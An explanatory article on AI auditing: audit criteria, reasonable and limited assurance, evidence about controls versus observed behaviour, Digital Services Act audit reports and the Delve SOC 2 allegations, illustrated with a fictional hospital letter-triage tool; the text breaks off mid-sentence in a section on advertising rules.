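# Compliance evidence and observed behaviour in AI auditing: what validation within defined parameters shows

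## What an AI audit checks and what its conclusion says

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements. Companies commission audits to find faults in their products, and regulators use them to test whether a company obeys the law. Outsiders use the results to decide how far to trust a system they cannot inspect themselves. Most of the vocabulary comes from two older practices, auditing company accounts and auditing management systems (an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for directing and checking its own work).

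ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) gives the usual definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging from it how far the subject fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence with, and they may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. Evidence is data that supports the existence or truth of something, and an auditor can get it by observation, measurement or test. Comparing the evidence with a criterion produces a finding of conformity or nonconformity. The conclusion is the overall result the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings against the purpose of the audit.

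*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) also describes an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, with standards, regulations or ethical guidelines set beforehand. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats this baseline as part of what makes something an audit. The baseline can consist of technical specifications, legal requirements or voluntary ethics principles. Without one, a tester may still learn a great deal about a system but has no standard by which to pass or fail it.

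A fictional hospital group uses an AI tool to flag urgent letters among the typed letters in which family doctors refer adult patients. The tool's specification, the document that sets out what it must do, allows at most 1 missed letter in 1,000 urgent ones. An auditor finds all the required policies in place, then runs 3,000 urgent test letters through the tool and sees no misses. The audit's criteria are the list of required policies and the limit of 1 in 1,000. The evidence is the policy documents and the record of the 3,000 results.

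How much such a conclusion is worth depends heavily on the criteria. Accountants who examine something other than past financial statements follow ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might judge by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. The two could reach different results about the same business. The IAASB therefore requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "The tool is safe for patients" would fail that test until someone defined "unsafe" and found a way to measure it. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is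 measurable and easy to understand, but it is less obviously complete, because a tool that flagged every letter would miss nothing and still not help the staff.

### The parties, and who does the checking

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report. In the hospital case, the hospital group is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the intended users are perhaps the referring doctors and the health regulator. Someone other than the responsible party can commission the work. The IAASB mentions a legislature and the intended users as examples.

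The report gives the last of these parties assurance, which is justified confidence for people who did none of the checking. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2022), in its edition of the same standard, says the practitioner's conclusion is designed to "enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users".

Writers on AI use "audit" and "assurance" in different ways. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a mainly retrospective check of a system's outcomes. They use "assurance" for an outside examination that also covers how the system was built, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) suggests nearly the reverse. He sees the auditor's independence as the main issue, so he suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" as a more fitting name when a product team examines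 its own product. A reader of an "AI assurance report" therefore needs to check who did the work and what they examined.

ISO sorts audits by who conducts them:

| Type | Who conducts it | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| First-party (internal) | The organisation itself, or someone acting for it | The hospital group's own quality department checks the tool |
| Second-party | A party with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer | The hospital group checks the company that sold it the tool |
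| Third-party | An independent auditing organisation, or a public authority | An outside certification body checks the hospital group |

Internal auditors usually have easier access to data and staff, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors, by contrast, may never see critical data. Sources also define these labels differently. Kim and colleagues count an assessment as third-party when the assessors are outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include an assessment by a separate department of the same company, which ISO would class as first-party.

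### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors in established fields offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, saying that the information accords with the criteria "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and words the conclusion negatively. For the letter tool, a reasonable assurance conclusion would read roughly as "the stated miss rate meets the criterion", and a limited assurance conclusion as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that it does not".

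The two sentences may sound much alike to an outsider, but the work behind them can differ a good deal. In a limited engagement, the auditor may examine fewer items and rely on questioning staff and on broad trends in the figures. The auditor may do little or no testing of controls, which are the policies, procedures and technical safeguards that should limit a risk. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance. A limited assurance report therefore has to summarise the procedures behind it, and a reader who skips the summary cannot tell where in that range the report falls.

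Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because, according to the IAASB, auditors test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and much of the available evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. One report may also give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance. For example, the hospital's auditor could give reasonable assurance about the policies but only limited assurance about the miss rate.

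The choice of level is partly commercial, since cost against benefit is one of the considerations. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, management decides what type of engagement it needs, and the accountants decide whether they expect to obtain the evidence for it.

Who took the measurement also matters. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject, and the auditor checks the resulting claim. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. In the fictional case, the auditor ran the 3,000 letters and saw the results. If the hospital group had run them itself and reported a figure, the auditor would have been examining that figure.

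### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, but audit reports often conflate them. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification, treats verification as a check of a system against its specifications, and validation as a check that the system meets "the implied and explicit needs of end-users and organizations". The draft applies both terms only to "some" AI systems and lists reasons why the work is hard. A system's surroundings can change until its inputs no longer resemble its training data, and small changes in an input can make its behaviour unstable.

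Verifying the letter tool means comparing its misses with the limit of 1 in 1,000. Validating it means checking that it does what the hospital's staff and patients need in the conditions where they will use it. For instance, the flags must reach someone who acts on them, and the letters must arrive in a form that the tool can read. The test on 3,000 letters is verification, and it contributes to validation only to the extent that the test letters resemble the ones that arrive on a working day. A tool can pass verification and fail validation because the specification may leave out something that matters.

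Audit texts often use "validated" for both, and standards do not use the terms consistently. The ISO/IEC draft notes that another standard, ISO/IEC 17029, uses the similar phrase "validation and verification" for a different audience and with a different scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. It uses "verification" more broadly still, to mean confirming any specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used for training. A press release that describes a system as "validated" may therefore mean only that the system met its specification.

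Validation in the strict sense is also limited to a specific use. ERA's *Validation*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency that reproduces ISO wording, defines it as confirming that the requirements "for a specific intended use or application" have been met. If the hospital validated a tool for letters, it would have to validate it again before using it to sort emergency calls.

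### Model, product or organisation

Audits also differ in what they examine. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that audits AI, says the subject might be a hiring algorithm's decisions or whether an organisation has carried out a risk assessment. Diakopoulos divides the possible subjects into the model, the application and the governance around them. In the hospital, the model is the trained component that scores each letter for urgency. The application is the product that contains the model, together with the cut-off score for flagging letters and the connection to the hospital's inbox. Governance covers the people and procedures that determine how the hospital uses the product and who answers for it.

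A good result for one of these does not guarantee a good result for the others. The model might rank every urgent letter correctly while a badly chosen cut-off leaves some unflagged. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole from a part or from a simplified version of it. In one of their examples, a model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but still enables harm once a developer builds it into software that chains many actions together. In another, an auditor tests a trial configuration and assumes it is the one customers use, although a new tool or a looser filter can materially change the risk. The error can also overstate the risk, since strong controls in the surrounding product may keep the risk from a worrying model low.

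Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. That seems right for a company with many models and internal uses, but it makes the audit long and expensive. An audit of one component is still useful if its report names the component and limits its conclusions to it.

### Two kinds of evidence

An AI audit uses broadly two kinds of evidence. Compliance evidence, such as the hospital's policy documents, shows that required controls, documents or test results exist and meet the criteria. Observed behaviour is what someone recorded the system doing in tests or in real use, such as the tool's response to each test letter.

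Compliance evidence and observed behaviour overlap, because a criterion can require a test. If the hospital's rules require a test of the miss rate before the tool goes into service, the record of the 3,000 letters shows how the tool behaved, and it is also compliance evidence because it shows that the required test was done and that the result was within the limit. Scaramuzza and colleagues observe that auditors who want to establish legal compliance typically use technical methods to gather evidence about a system's properties. An auditor checking compliance needs to know only that the test was done as the rules require and that the miss rate was within the limit. Someone interested in behaviour will also want to know which letters were tested and how they differ from those that were not.

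Kim and colleagues cite Jakob Mökander's distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the system's own properties. Mökander found little dialogue between the two lines of work. Kim and colleagues' framework combines them, using interviews with the people involved and an examination of data, models and experimental results, because they regard process and outcome as "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality. They take it as a widely accepted premise that a better process causes better outcomes. They do not try to prove this, which they point out would need long studies across many fields.

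### What the report on the letter tool may say

The hospital's auditor can now write, for example: "At the date of our audit, the hospital group had the required policies in place. In our test of 3,000 urgent, typed referral letters about adults, the version of the tool we examined missed none. This result is within the specified limit of 1 missed letter in 1,000." Each qualification limits the conclusion to a particular use, input, measure, version or period. DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the template that accompanies Kim and colleagues' framework, sets similar limits with blanks for the system, the organisation, the date, the people interviewed and the material reviewed.

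A summary can easily drop the limits stated in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for the lowest of their proposed assurance levels. It first states that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used access through the company's API, then says "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Without those details, the finding could easily become "the system cannot assist with cyberattacks", which the evaluation did not establish.

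A hurried reader of the hospital report could similarly mistake "missed none" for a claim that the tool never misses an urgent letter. If the tool's true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would still miss none of 3,000 randomly chosen urgent letters about one time in twenty. Provided that the test letters are typical, the result is good evidence that the rate is below the limit, but it does not show that the rate is zero. The reader may also assume that the tool works on handwritten letters or letters about children, which the auditor did not test, or that next year's version will do as well. Others may conclude that urgent patients now see a doctor sooner, although the auditor checked only whether the tool flagged their letters.

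The two findings together also don't show that the policies are working. The auditor has shown that the policies are in place and that the tool missed nothing, but not that the tool missed nothing because of the policies.

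## Evidence that rules and controls are in place

Suppose one of the hospital group's policies deals with urgent letters that the tool misses. Each week a nurse reads 50 randomly chosen letters that the tool did not flag and logs any that are urgent. This check is a control. An auditor who wants to rely on it needs evidence that it exists, that the nurse does it, and that it would expose a faulty tool.

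### Five ways to gather the evidence

According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), auditors working under ISAE 3000 use five procedures from financial auditing. The table applies each one to the nurse's check.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines records, documents, samples of code or system settings | Reads the nurse's log |
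| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Sits with the nurse during one weekly check |
| Inquiry | Questions knowledgeable people, typically managers | Asks the nurse's manager what happens when an urgent letter turns up |
| Confirmation | Gets corroboration directly from a third party | Asks the tool's supplier whether the hospital reported the missed letters |
| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure again independently | Reads the same 50 letters and compares the result with the log |

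"Observation" here means watching people at work. It differs from observed behaviour, which is the record of what the AI system does. Re-performance comes closest to testing the tool, because the auditor reads letters the tool has already sorted. But the auditor is mainly checking the nurse's reading, and sees the tool's mistakes only if the sample happens to contain some.

The procedures differ in strength. The nurse could fill in a month of log entries in one afternoon, and she may read more carefully while an auditor is watching. Inquiry is weak on its own because a manager may describe the policy rather than the practice. *ISA 330*, an international standard for audits of financial statements, requires auditors who test a control to combine inquiry with other procedures, and to obtain more persuasive evidence the more they rely on the control. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB's *ISAE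 3000* similarly requires auditors to do more than question the responsible staff before they decide that an organisation has implemented the controls over the information it reports. If two sources conflict, such as when the manager describes a weekly check but the log has a gap in August, the auditor has to work out what further steps would settle the matter.

### Design and operation

A control's design is sound if the control would achieve its aim when staff follow it, while its operation concerns whether staff did follow it and whether it worked. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), the local edition of the standard ISAE 3402, bases two types of report on this distinction. The standard covers companies that provide services, such as payroll, that affect their customers' accounts. A type 1 report covers the description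 and design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period, and must describe the auditor's tests and their results.

A written procedure and the first week's log might be enough for a type 1 conclusion about the nurse's check. A type 2 conclusion for March to August would need evidence from across those six months, including the weeks when the nurse was on holiday.

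In both types of report, the auditor judges the controls against objectives that the company states in its own description, although a law or an outside body may have specified them. The choice of objective matters because "a nurse checks 50 letters a week" is much easier to meet than "staff find every missed urgent letter within a week". The standard offers some protection by requiring auditors to turn down an engagement whose scope is too limited to be useful to the company's customers.

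A company may also exclude its subcontractors' controls from the report, which accountants call the carve-out method. The report must still describe what the subcontractors do and cover how the company monitors them. If an AI company built its product on another firm's model and used this method, its report could be accurate but leave out nearly everything that shaped the model's behaviour.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

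The best-known standard for AI controls is probably ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself internally and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which apply and must justify leaving any out.

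A certification body, usually a private company, then checks whether the management system meets these requirements. It normally issues the certificate for three years and returns each year for a shorter audit. The certificate states its scope, which may be the whole company or only one division.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, governs the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. The accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company checks its own AI. ISO/IEC 42006 should make a certificate more trustworthy, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

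According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, not a technical specification for individual AI systems, so a certificate does not automatically mean that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. The standard contains no maximum miss rate for a letter tool or for anything else. The hospital group could meet the requirements by setting its own limit, measuring the tool against it and responding when the tool exceeded it. Another hospital could hold the same certificate with a limit ten times higher. The certifier's auditors may well read the test results, but they do so to check whether the organisation tests its systems as its procedures require. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids certified organisations to put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because customers might think the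 product itself was certified.

### From controls to behaviour

People often treat evidence about controls as if it were evidence about the system. The reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

1. The control exists.
2. It operated throughout the period.
3. It addresses the behaviour in question.
4. Nothing else produces that behaviour.
5. Therefore the system behaves acceptably.

The easiest premise to establish is that a control exists. An auditor can read the written procedure and see that the hospital has assigned a nurse to carry it out. The main danger is that the document describes a safeguard nobody has set up.

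Showing that the control operated is harder, because the auditor needs evidence from the whole period and can usually examine only part of it. A control can also operate without achieving its purpose. TikTok, for example, tells users why it recommended a video. Solarova and colleagues cite research on accounts that had never left a comment, in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos. An auditor who checked only that explanations appeared would have found the control operating, without learning that the explanations were unreliable evidence of how the recommendations work.

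Whether the control addresses missed letters depends on whether it is designed to catch each one or to reveal a faulty tool. Suppose the hospital receives 2,000 letters a week, of which 200 are urgent, and the tool misses 1 urgent letter in 100, ten times the limit. It then misses about 2 a week, among roughly 1,800 unflagged letters. A nurse who reads 50 of the unflagged letters each week has only about a 5 per cent chance of finding a missed one in any given week. Over a year she would find about 3 of the 104 missed letters, so about 100 urgent patients would still wait even though the control operated perfectly. The check is better at revealing a faulty tool, though slow, since the nurse has roughly an even chance of finding her first missed letter within three months.

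The premise that nothing else produces the behaviour is the hardest to support, and auditors rarely state it. The nurse samples only letters that the tool read and did not flag, so she may never see scanned letters that it could not open or letters that a receptionist filed by hand on a busy day. Urgent letters among these would go unanswered, and the log would show no problem. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know every way a letter can be missed, which a list of controls cannot show. Most AI systems have no equivalent of the independent records that financial auditors can often compare with a company's books. A bank statement, for example, will normally show a payment that bypassed the company's approval procedure.

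Doubts about the separate premises also add up. If an auditor were 90 per cent confident of each of the four, and the premises were independent, the auditor should be only about 66 per cent confident that all four were true. If any premise is false, the evidence about controls no longer supports the conclusion, and the auditor has to find out how the tool behaves in some other way. The tool might still work very well with no nurse checking it, so the remaining 34 per cent is not the chance that the tool is unacceptable.

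Autischer and colleagues worked on facial emotion recognition software for an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's expression. They first assessed an early version against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and found a number of failings. They then rebuilt the model and tested it as they improved it, which revealed further shortcomings in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance. This is one system, and the team assessed its own work, but it suggests that a review of documents can miss faults that show up when someone runs the software.

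### Why auditors examine the controls

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors had come to examine systems of control instead of the work itself. He was writing mainly about Britain, where auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government from the 1980s. Outside auditors could hardly judge surgery or teaching directly, and checking every piece of work would have cost too much. But they could check whether an organisation had a system for monitoring its own quality.

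Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, and Power saw two dangers in this. The records may stop reflecting the work, so that staff maintain a paper system for the auditor and otherwise carry on as before. Alternatively, the audit may make the work worse, as people put their effort into whatever they can document. He also observed that when an audited organisation fails, the usual response is to demand more auditing, and few people ask whether auditing was the right tool.

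Power's argument helps explain why auditors pay so much attention to whether a control exists and has operated, and so little to whether anything else could cause the same harm. Organisations keep records of their controls, but not of the routes to harm they overlooked. However, his book interprets a broad social change and does not show that any particular control is ineffective. One of the reasons he gives, the cost of direct testing, is also weaker for AI than for surgery. An auditor cannot ask a surgeon to repeat an operation 3,000 times, but can often run 3,000 letters through a tool in an afternoon. When auditors have that access, cost does little to justify examining only the paperwork.

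### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act show what auditors do when a law is partly about the behaviour of algorithms. The Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the platforms choose and pay the auditors. Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. Two accounting firms carried out these audits, with EY auditing YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG auditing TikTok. All four audits followed ISAE 3000.

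The researchers compared how the auditors had handled three provisions. The first requires platforms to let users change how the recommender system chooses what they see. The second bans advertising based on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour) when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The third bans targeting advertising at anyone by profiling them with sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions.

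| Provision | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| No profiling-based advertising to minors | Reported that YouTube tells minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure | Accepted the age that users state as "reasonable certainty" | Left age determination unexamined |
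| No targeting by sensitive data | Found that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts make the data controller responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested that TikTok blocks advertisements containing banned keywords |

Only the YouTube auditors reported checking whether recommendations changed when a user changed the settings, and they did not report by how much. On Facebook and Instagram, the same firm checked that the option existed. That check would not show whether a user who selected the option still saw much the same videos as before.

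The evidence on sensitive data has a similar weakness. YouTube may offer advertisers no category for people with diabetes, but they might reach much the same people through permitted categories. A keyword filter does not stop an advertisement that uses none of the banned words. These controls address only the most obvious route to the prohibited result. Meta's contracts establish who is responsible for the data, but they are poor evidence of which data advertisers used.

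TikTok did worst in the audits, and Solarova and colleagues point out that it received negative conclusions where its auditors had admitted limits to what they could assess. The other platforms received positive conclusions despite comparable difficulties. For the recommender system, the question KPMG asked seems to explain much of the difference. EY's wording describes functions that worked when its auditors looked at them. KPMG wanted to know whether the options had altered the recommendations throughout the period, during which TikTok kept changing its systems, and it could not get sufficient evidence on all the changes. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor without sufficient evidence cannot properly give a clean conclusion. In ISAE 3402 terms, KPMG was looking for type 2 evidence, while EY's wording supports something closer to type 1.

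KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the European Commission already had proceedings under way. Differences between the four platforms' audit conclusions may reflect how the auditors worked more than how the platforms behaved, so TikTok might look like the least compliant to a reader who compares only the conclusions.

The study has limits too. One firm audited TikTok and another audited the other three platforms, so nobody can separate the effect of the auditor from that of the platform. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. They also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical and suggested that the method may be too coarse to tell the platforms apart. That is possible, but Meta owns both and may run the same controls on each. The researchers specialise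 in behavioural audits and recommend them as the remedy, for instance with simulated accounts of teenagers and adults. They acknowledge that their specialism may have led them to stress technical shortcomings.

Solarova and colleagues' findings cover the work of two firms in the first round of audits. They acknowledge that methods may differ in later rounds, so the study is not good evidence of how the auditors work now.

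### The Delve allegations

Nobody in this debate suggests that EY and KPMG invented evidence, though they may have gathered too little. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for compliance audits, of inventing evidence. Most of the allegations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over its customers' information. *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, in the Journal of Accountancy, stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. A licensed accountant has to sign the report, and it carries the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

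DeepDelver (2026), a former client of Delve, alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place and ready-made records of security simulations. Delve also allegedly wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and audit firms then allegedly approved them without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of leaked reports in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text, with the same grammatical errors. All 259 type 2 reports contained the same auditor's conclusion word for word, including a sentence with a word missing.

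Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it issues no audit reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and form their own opinions. It describes the minutes and policies as templates for customers to review and change, and argues that reports based on the same standards will naturally overlap. Later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Delve offered free re-audits, said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also maintained that an attacker had stolen company data and used it for a smear campaign.

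In April 2026, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Delve no longer appeared in the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the allegations against Delve remain unproven.

The repeated text does not show that nobody tested the controls, because accountants routinely use standard wording for their conclusions. The missing word mostly shows that nobody proofread the text. The alleged timing is much more serious. A type 2 report covers a whole period, so a conclusion written before the period ended, as alleged, cannot rest on a test of the whole period.

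Both sides accept that Delve supplied text for minutes and policies, but they disagree about whether Delve meant customers to replace it. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. A busy company can thus produce false evidence without an elaborate fraud, by accepting a document that describes what it ought to be doing.

If the allegations are true, they undermine the claims that the controls existed and operated. The remedies are fairly well known and include auditors designing their own tests, third-party confirmation, re-performance, and checks on the auditors themselves. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes guidance from the American Institute of CPAs for peer reviewers, who examine other accounting firms' work, as firms take on more SOC 2 work.

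None of these remedies would make an honest SOC 2 report cover more than it does. Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted by IANS, explains that even a type 2 report was "never meant to be a security guarantee". It attests only that specific controls within a chosen scope operated effectively for a limited time. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* says that cases like the one alleged are probably not the norm, but warns that SOC 2 reports may also have material gaps "by design", and that customers may accept them without checking the scope closely. The hospital's log shows how such gaps can arise without dishonesty, since every entry may be true even though the letters that the tool could not open are missing.

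### What evidence about controls can reach

Evidence about controls can answer many questions without a long chain of inference. If the law requires a hospital to keep records of how it uses the tool, an auditor can inspect the records. Several duties in the EU's AI Act can be checked this way. The premises about behaviour are needed only for conclusions about behaviour.

Some important facts also leave no trace in a system's outputs. Referral letters contain medical details, and no number of test letters will show how long the supplier keeps them, who can read them, or whether the supplier uses them to train other products. An auditor can learn a good deal about this from contracts, access records and storage settings. If the tool misses nothing in a test, the auditor cannot see how staff would respond to a miss, and has to look at past incidents or run a drill. If a manager put the tool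 into service after it had failed a test, the evidence will be in emails and approval forms. Solarova and colleagues criticise conventional audits but want to keep them, because behavioural audits cannot assess a platform's security practices, governance or policy documents.

Controls can also give an auditor evidence about future versions of a system. A one-off test of 3,000 letters applies only to the version that the auditor tested. But if the hospital has a rule that nobody may install an update until it has passed the same test, and has followed that rule for the last six updates, the auditor has some reason to trust the seventh.

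Some evidence also supports Kim and colleagues' assumption that requirements for process and documentation improve the systems themselves. In the emotion recognition project, the Fraunhofer criteria led the team to find more representative data, and the improved model was more accurate and fairer across demographic groups. But the Fraunhofer catalogue contains detailed questions about the system itself, so the result is weaker evidence for the effect of a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which concentrates on the organisation.

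A control can also produce evidence about behaviour as it operates. In a year the nurse reads 2,600 letters from real patients, and if the tool misses 1 urgent letter in 100, she will find about 3 missed ones. Scaled up to all the unflagged letters, 3 finds suggest about 108 misses a year, when the specification allows about 10. The estimate is rough because there are so few finds, but even the low end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 22, still twice the limit. An auditor who used the log only to confirm that the nurse had done her 52 checks would report that the control was working and overlook its evidence that the tool was faulty.

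## Evidence from watching what the system does

A behavioural audit aims to collect the kind of evidence that the nurse's log contained by accident. The auditor gives a system inputs, or gathers its real outputs, and analyses what it does. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) adopts a common definition, in which the auditor queries an algorithm repeatedly and systematically and uses the outputs to infer something about its "opaque inner workings". This does not require the company's source code, so outsiders can do much of it without permission.

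### Where the observations come from

| Source | Access it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs | A way to submit inputs and read the outputs | How the system handles cases the auditor picks, including rare ones | Real inputs may differ |
| Simulated users | Accounts on the service and software to run them | How the system's response changes with one feature of the user | The accounts may not behave like people |
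| Donated data | Volunteers who hand over their own records | What real people saw | Volunteers may be untypical, and the auditor cannot vary one thing at a time |
| Production logs | The operator's cooperation, or a legal right to the data | What the system did for all its users over a long period | The operator decides what to record |
| Incident reports | Reports from users, staff or companies | Harm that nobody thought to test for | Many incidents go unreported, and the count rises with use |

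Testing with chosen inputs, such as the 3,000 letters in the hospital case, works well for a tool that treats each letter the same way regardless of what came before it. It works less well for a recommender system, which chooses what to show each user partly based on what that user has already watched. Auditors of social media therefore often use sock puppets, which are simulated users with accounts that a program operates by following a script.

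*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that a script keeps the user's own whims out of the results. But according to *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025), a comparison with real users is needed to tell whether the effects extend to them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) offers a partial answer. It has a language model act as simulated people whose characteristics come from survey data, and compares versions of the same person that differ in one attribute. The model's biases should cancel out if they are the same in both versions.

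Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a platform for their own records and donate them to researchers. Diakopoulos considers donated data stronger evidence than simulation because it reflects what people actually experienced. However, an auditor cannot change a donor's age from 16 to 21, for example, to see how the results change.

Production logs give the widest view, but outsiders rarely see them. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) that external researchers can typically only try inputs and read outputs (black-box access), while a company's own teams can also inspect the model and its training (white-box access). Trusted outside auditors have access between these two levels. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request a platform's non-public data, but the request must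 concern risks to society that the Act calls systemic. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes the procedure as complex.

Data can also disappear before a researcher obtains it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what simulated users saw on TikTok between July and November 2024 with what TikTok's interface for researchers returned from March 2025 onwards. Users had since deleted some of the missing videos or made them private, and moderators had removed others, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to see.

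Logs are useful only if they hold enough detail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends recording near misses, human corrections and the model version, as well as accidents. In the hospital, this would mean logging each time a receptionist moved an unflagged letter to the urgent pile. More detail makes a failure easier to trace but puts privacy at risk, because finding out why the tool missed a letter requires keeping the letter. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats this conflict as unavoidable.

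### Testing before release and observing in use

In tests before release, the auditor chooses the cases and usually knows the right answers. Diakopoulos considers these tests particularly necessary for rare or high-risk situations. For example, a hospital should check whether a tool recognises the symptoms of meningitis before using it with real patients.

Once a system is in use, its surroundings change, and it may cause some of those changes. Suppose the referring doctors learn that the tool looks for certain words and start putting them in every letter. The tool would then receive letters unlike those it was tested on. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that, for reasons like this, many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after release, and that auditing should therefore continue throughout a system's life.

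One difficulty with observing a system in use is that the right answer may come late or never. The hospital doesn't know that an unflagged letter was urgent until someone reads it or the patient gets worse. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who watch for changes in the product's performance, and the organisations that use it, which check how it fits into clinical work. But each may hold data the other lacks. For example, the supplier of the letter tool might have scores from 40 hospitals but not know what happened to the patients.

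*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of advanced AI apply post-release monitoring methods, such as activity logs and user feedback, inconsistently and rarely standardise them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reports that most of the sources it reviews make claims about live use without evaluating them. One vendor, for instance, reports having monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but this figure doesn't show how many faults the monitoring caught.

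### What the law counts as an advertisement

An experiment on TikTok shows what a behavioural audit can add to a check of the rules. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok profiles minors for advertising. Solarova also led the study of the platforms' formal audits.

The Digital Services Act's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, in Article 28(2), applies only to what the Act defines as an advertisement. Article 3(r) covers information that promotes someone's message, commercial or otherwise, and that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". The platform itself must therefore be paid for the promotion. A video about a lipstick is an advertisement under the Act if a cosmetics company pays TikTok to show it, but not if the company only pays an influencer to praise the lipstick in a video,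 although a viewer may notice little difference.

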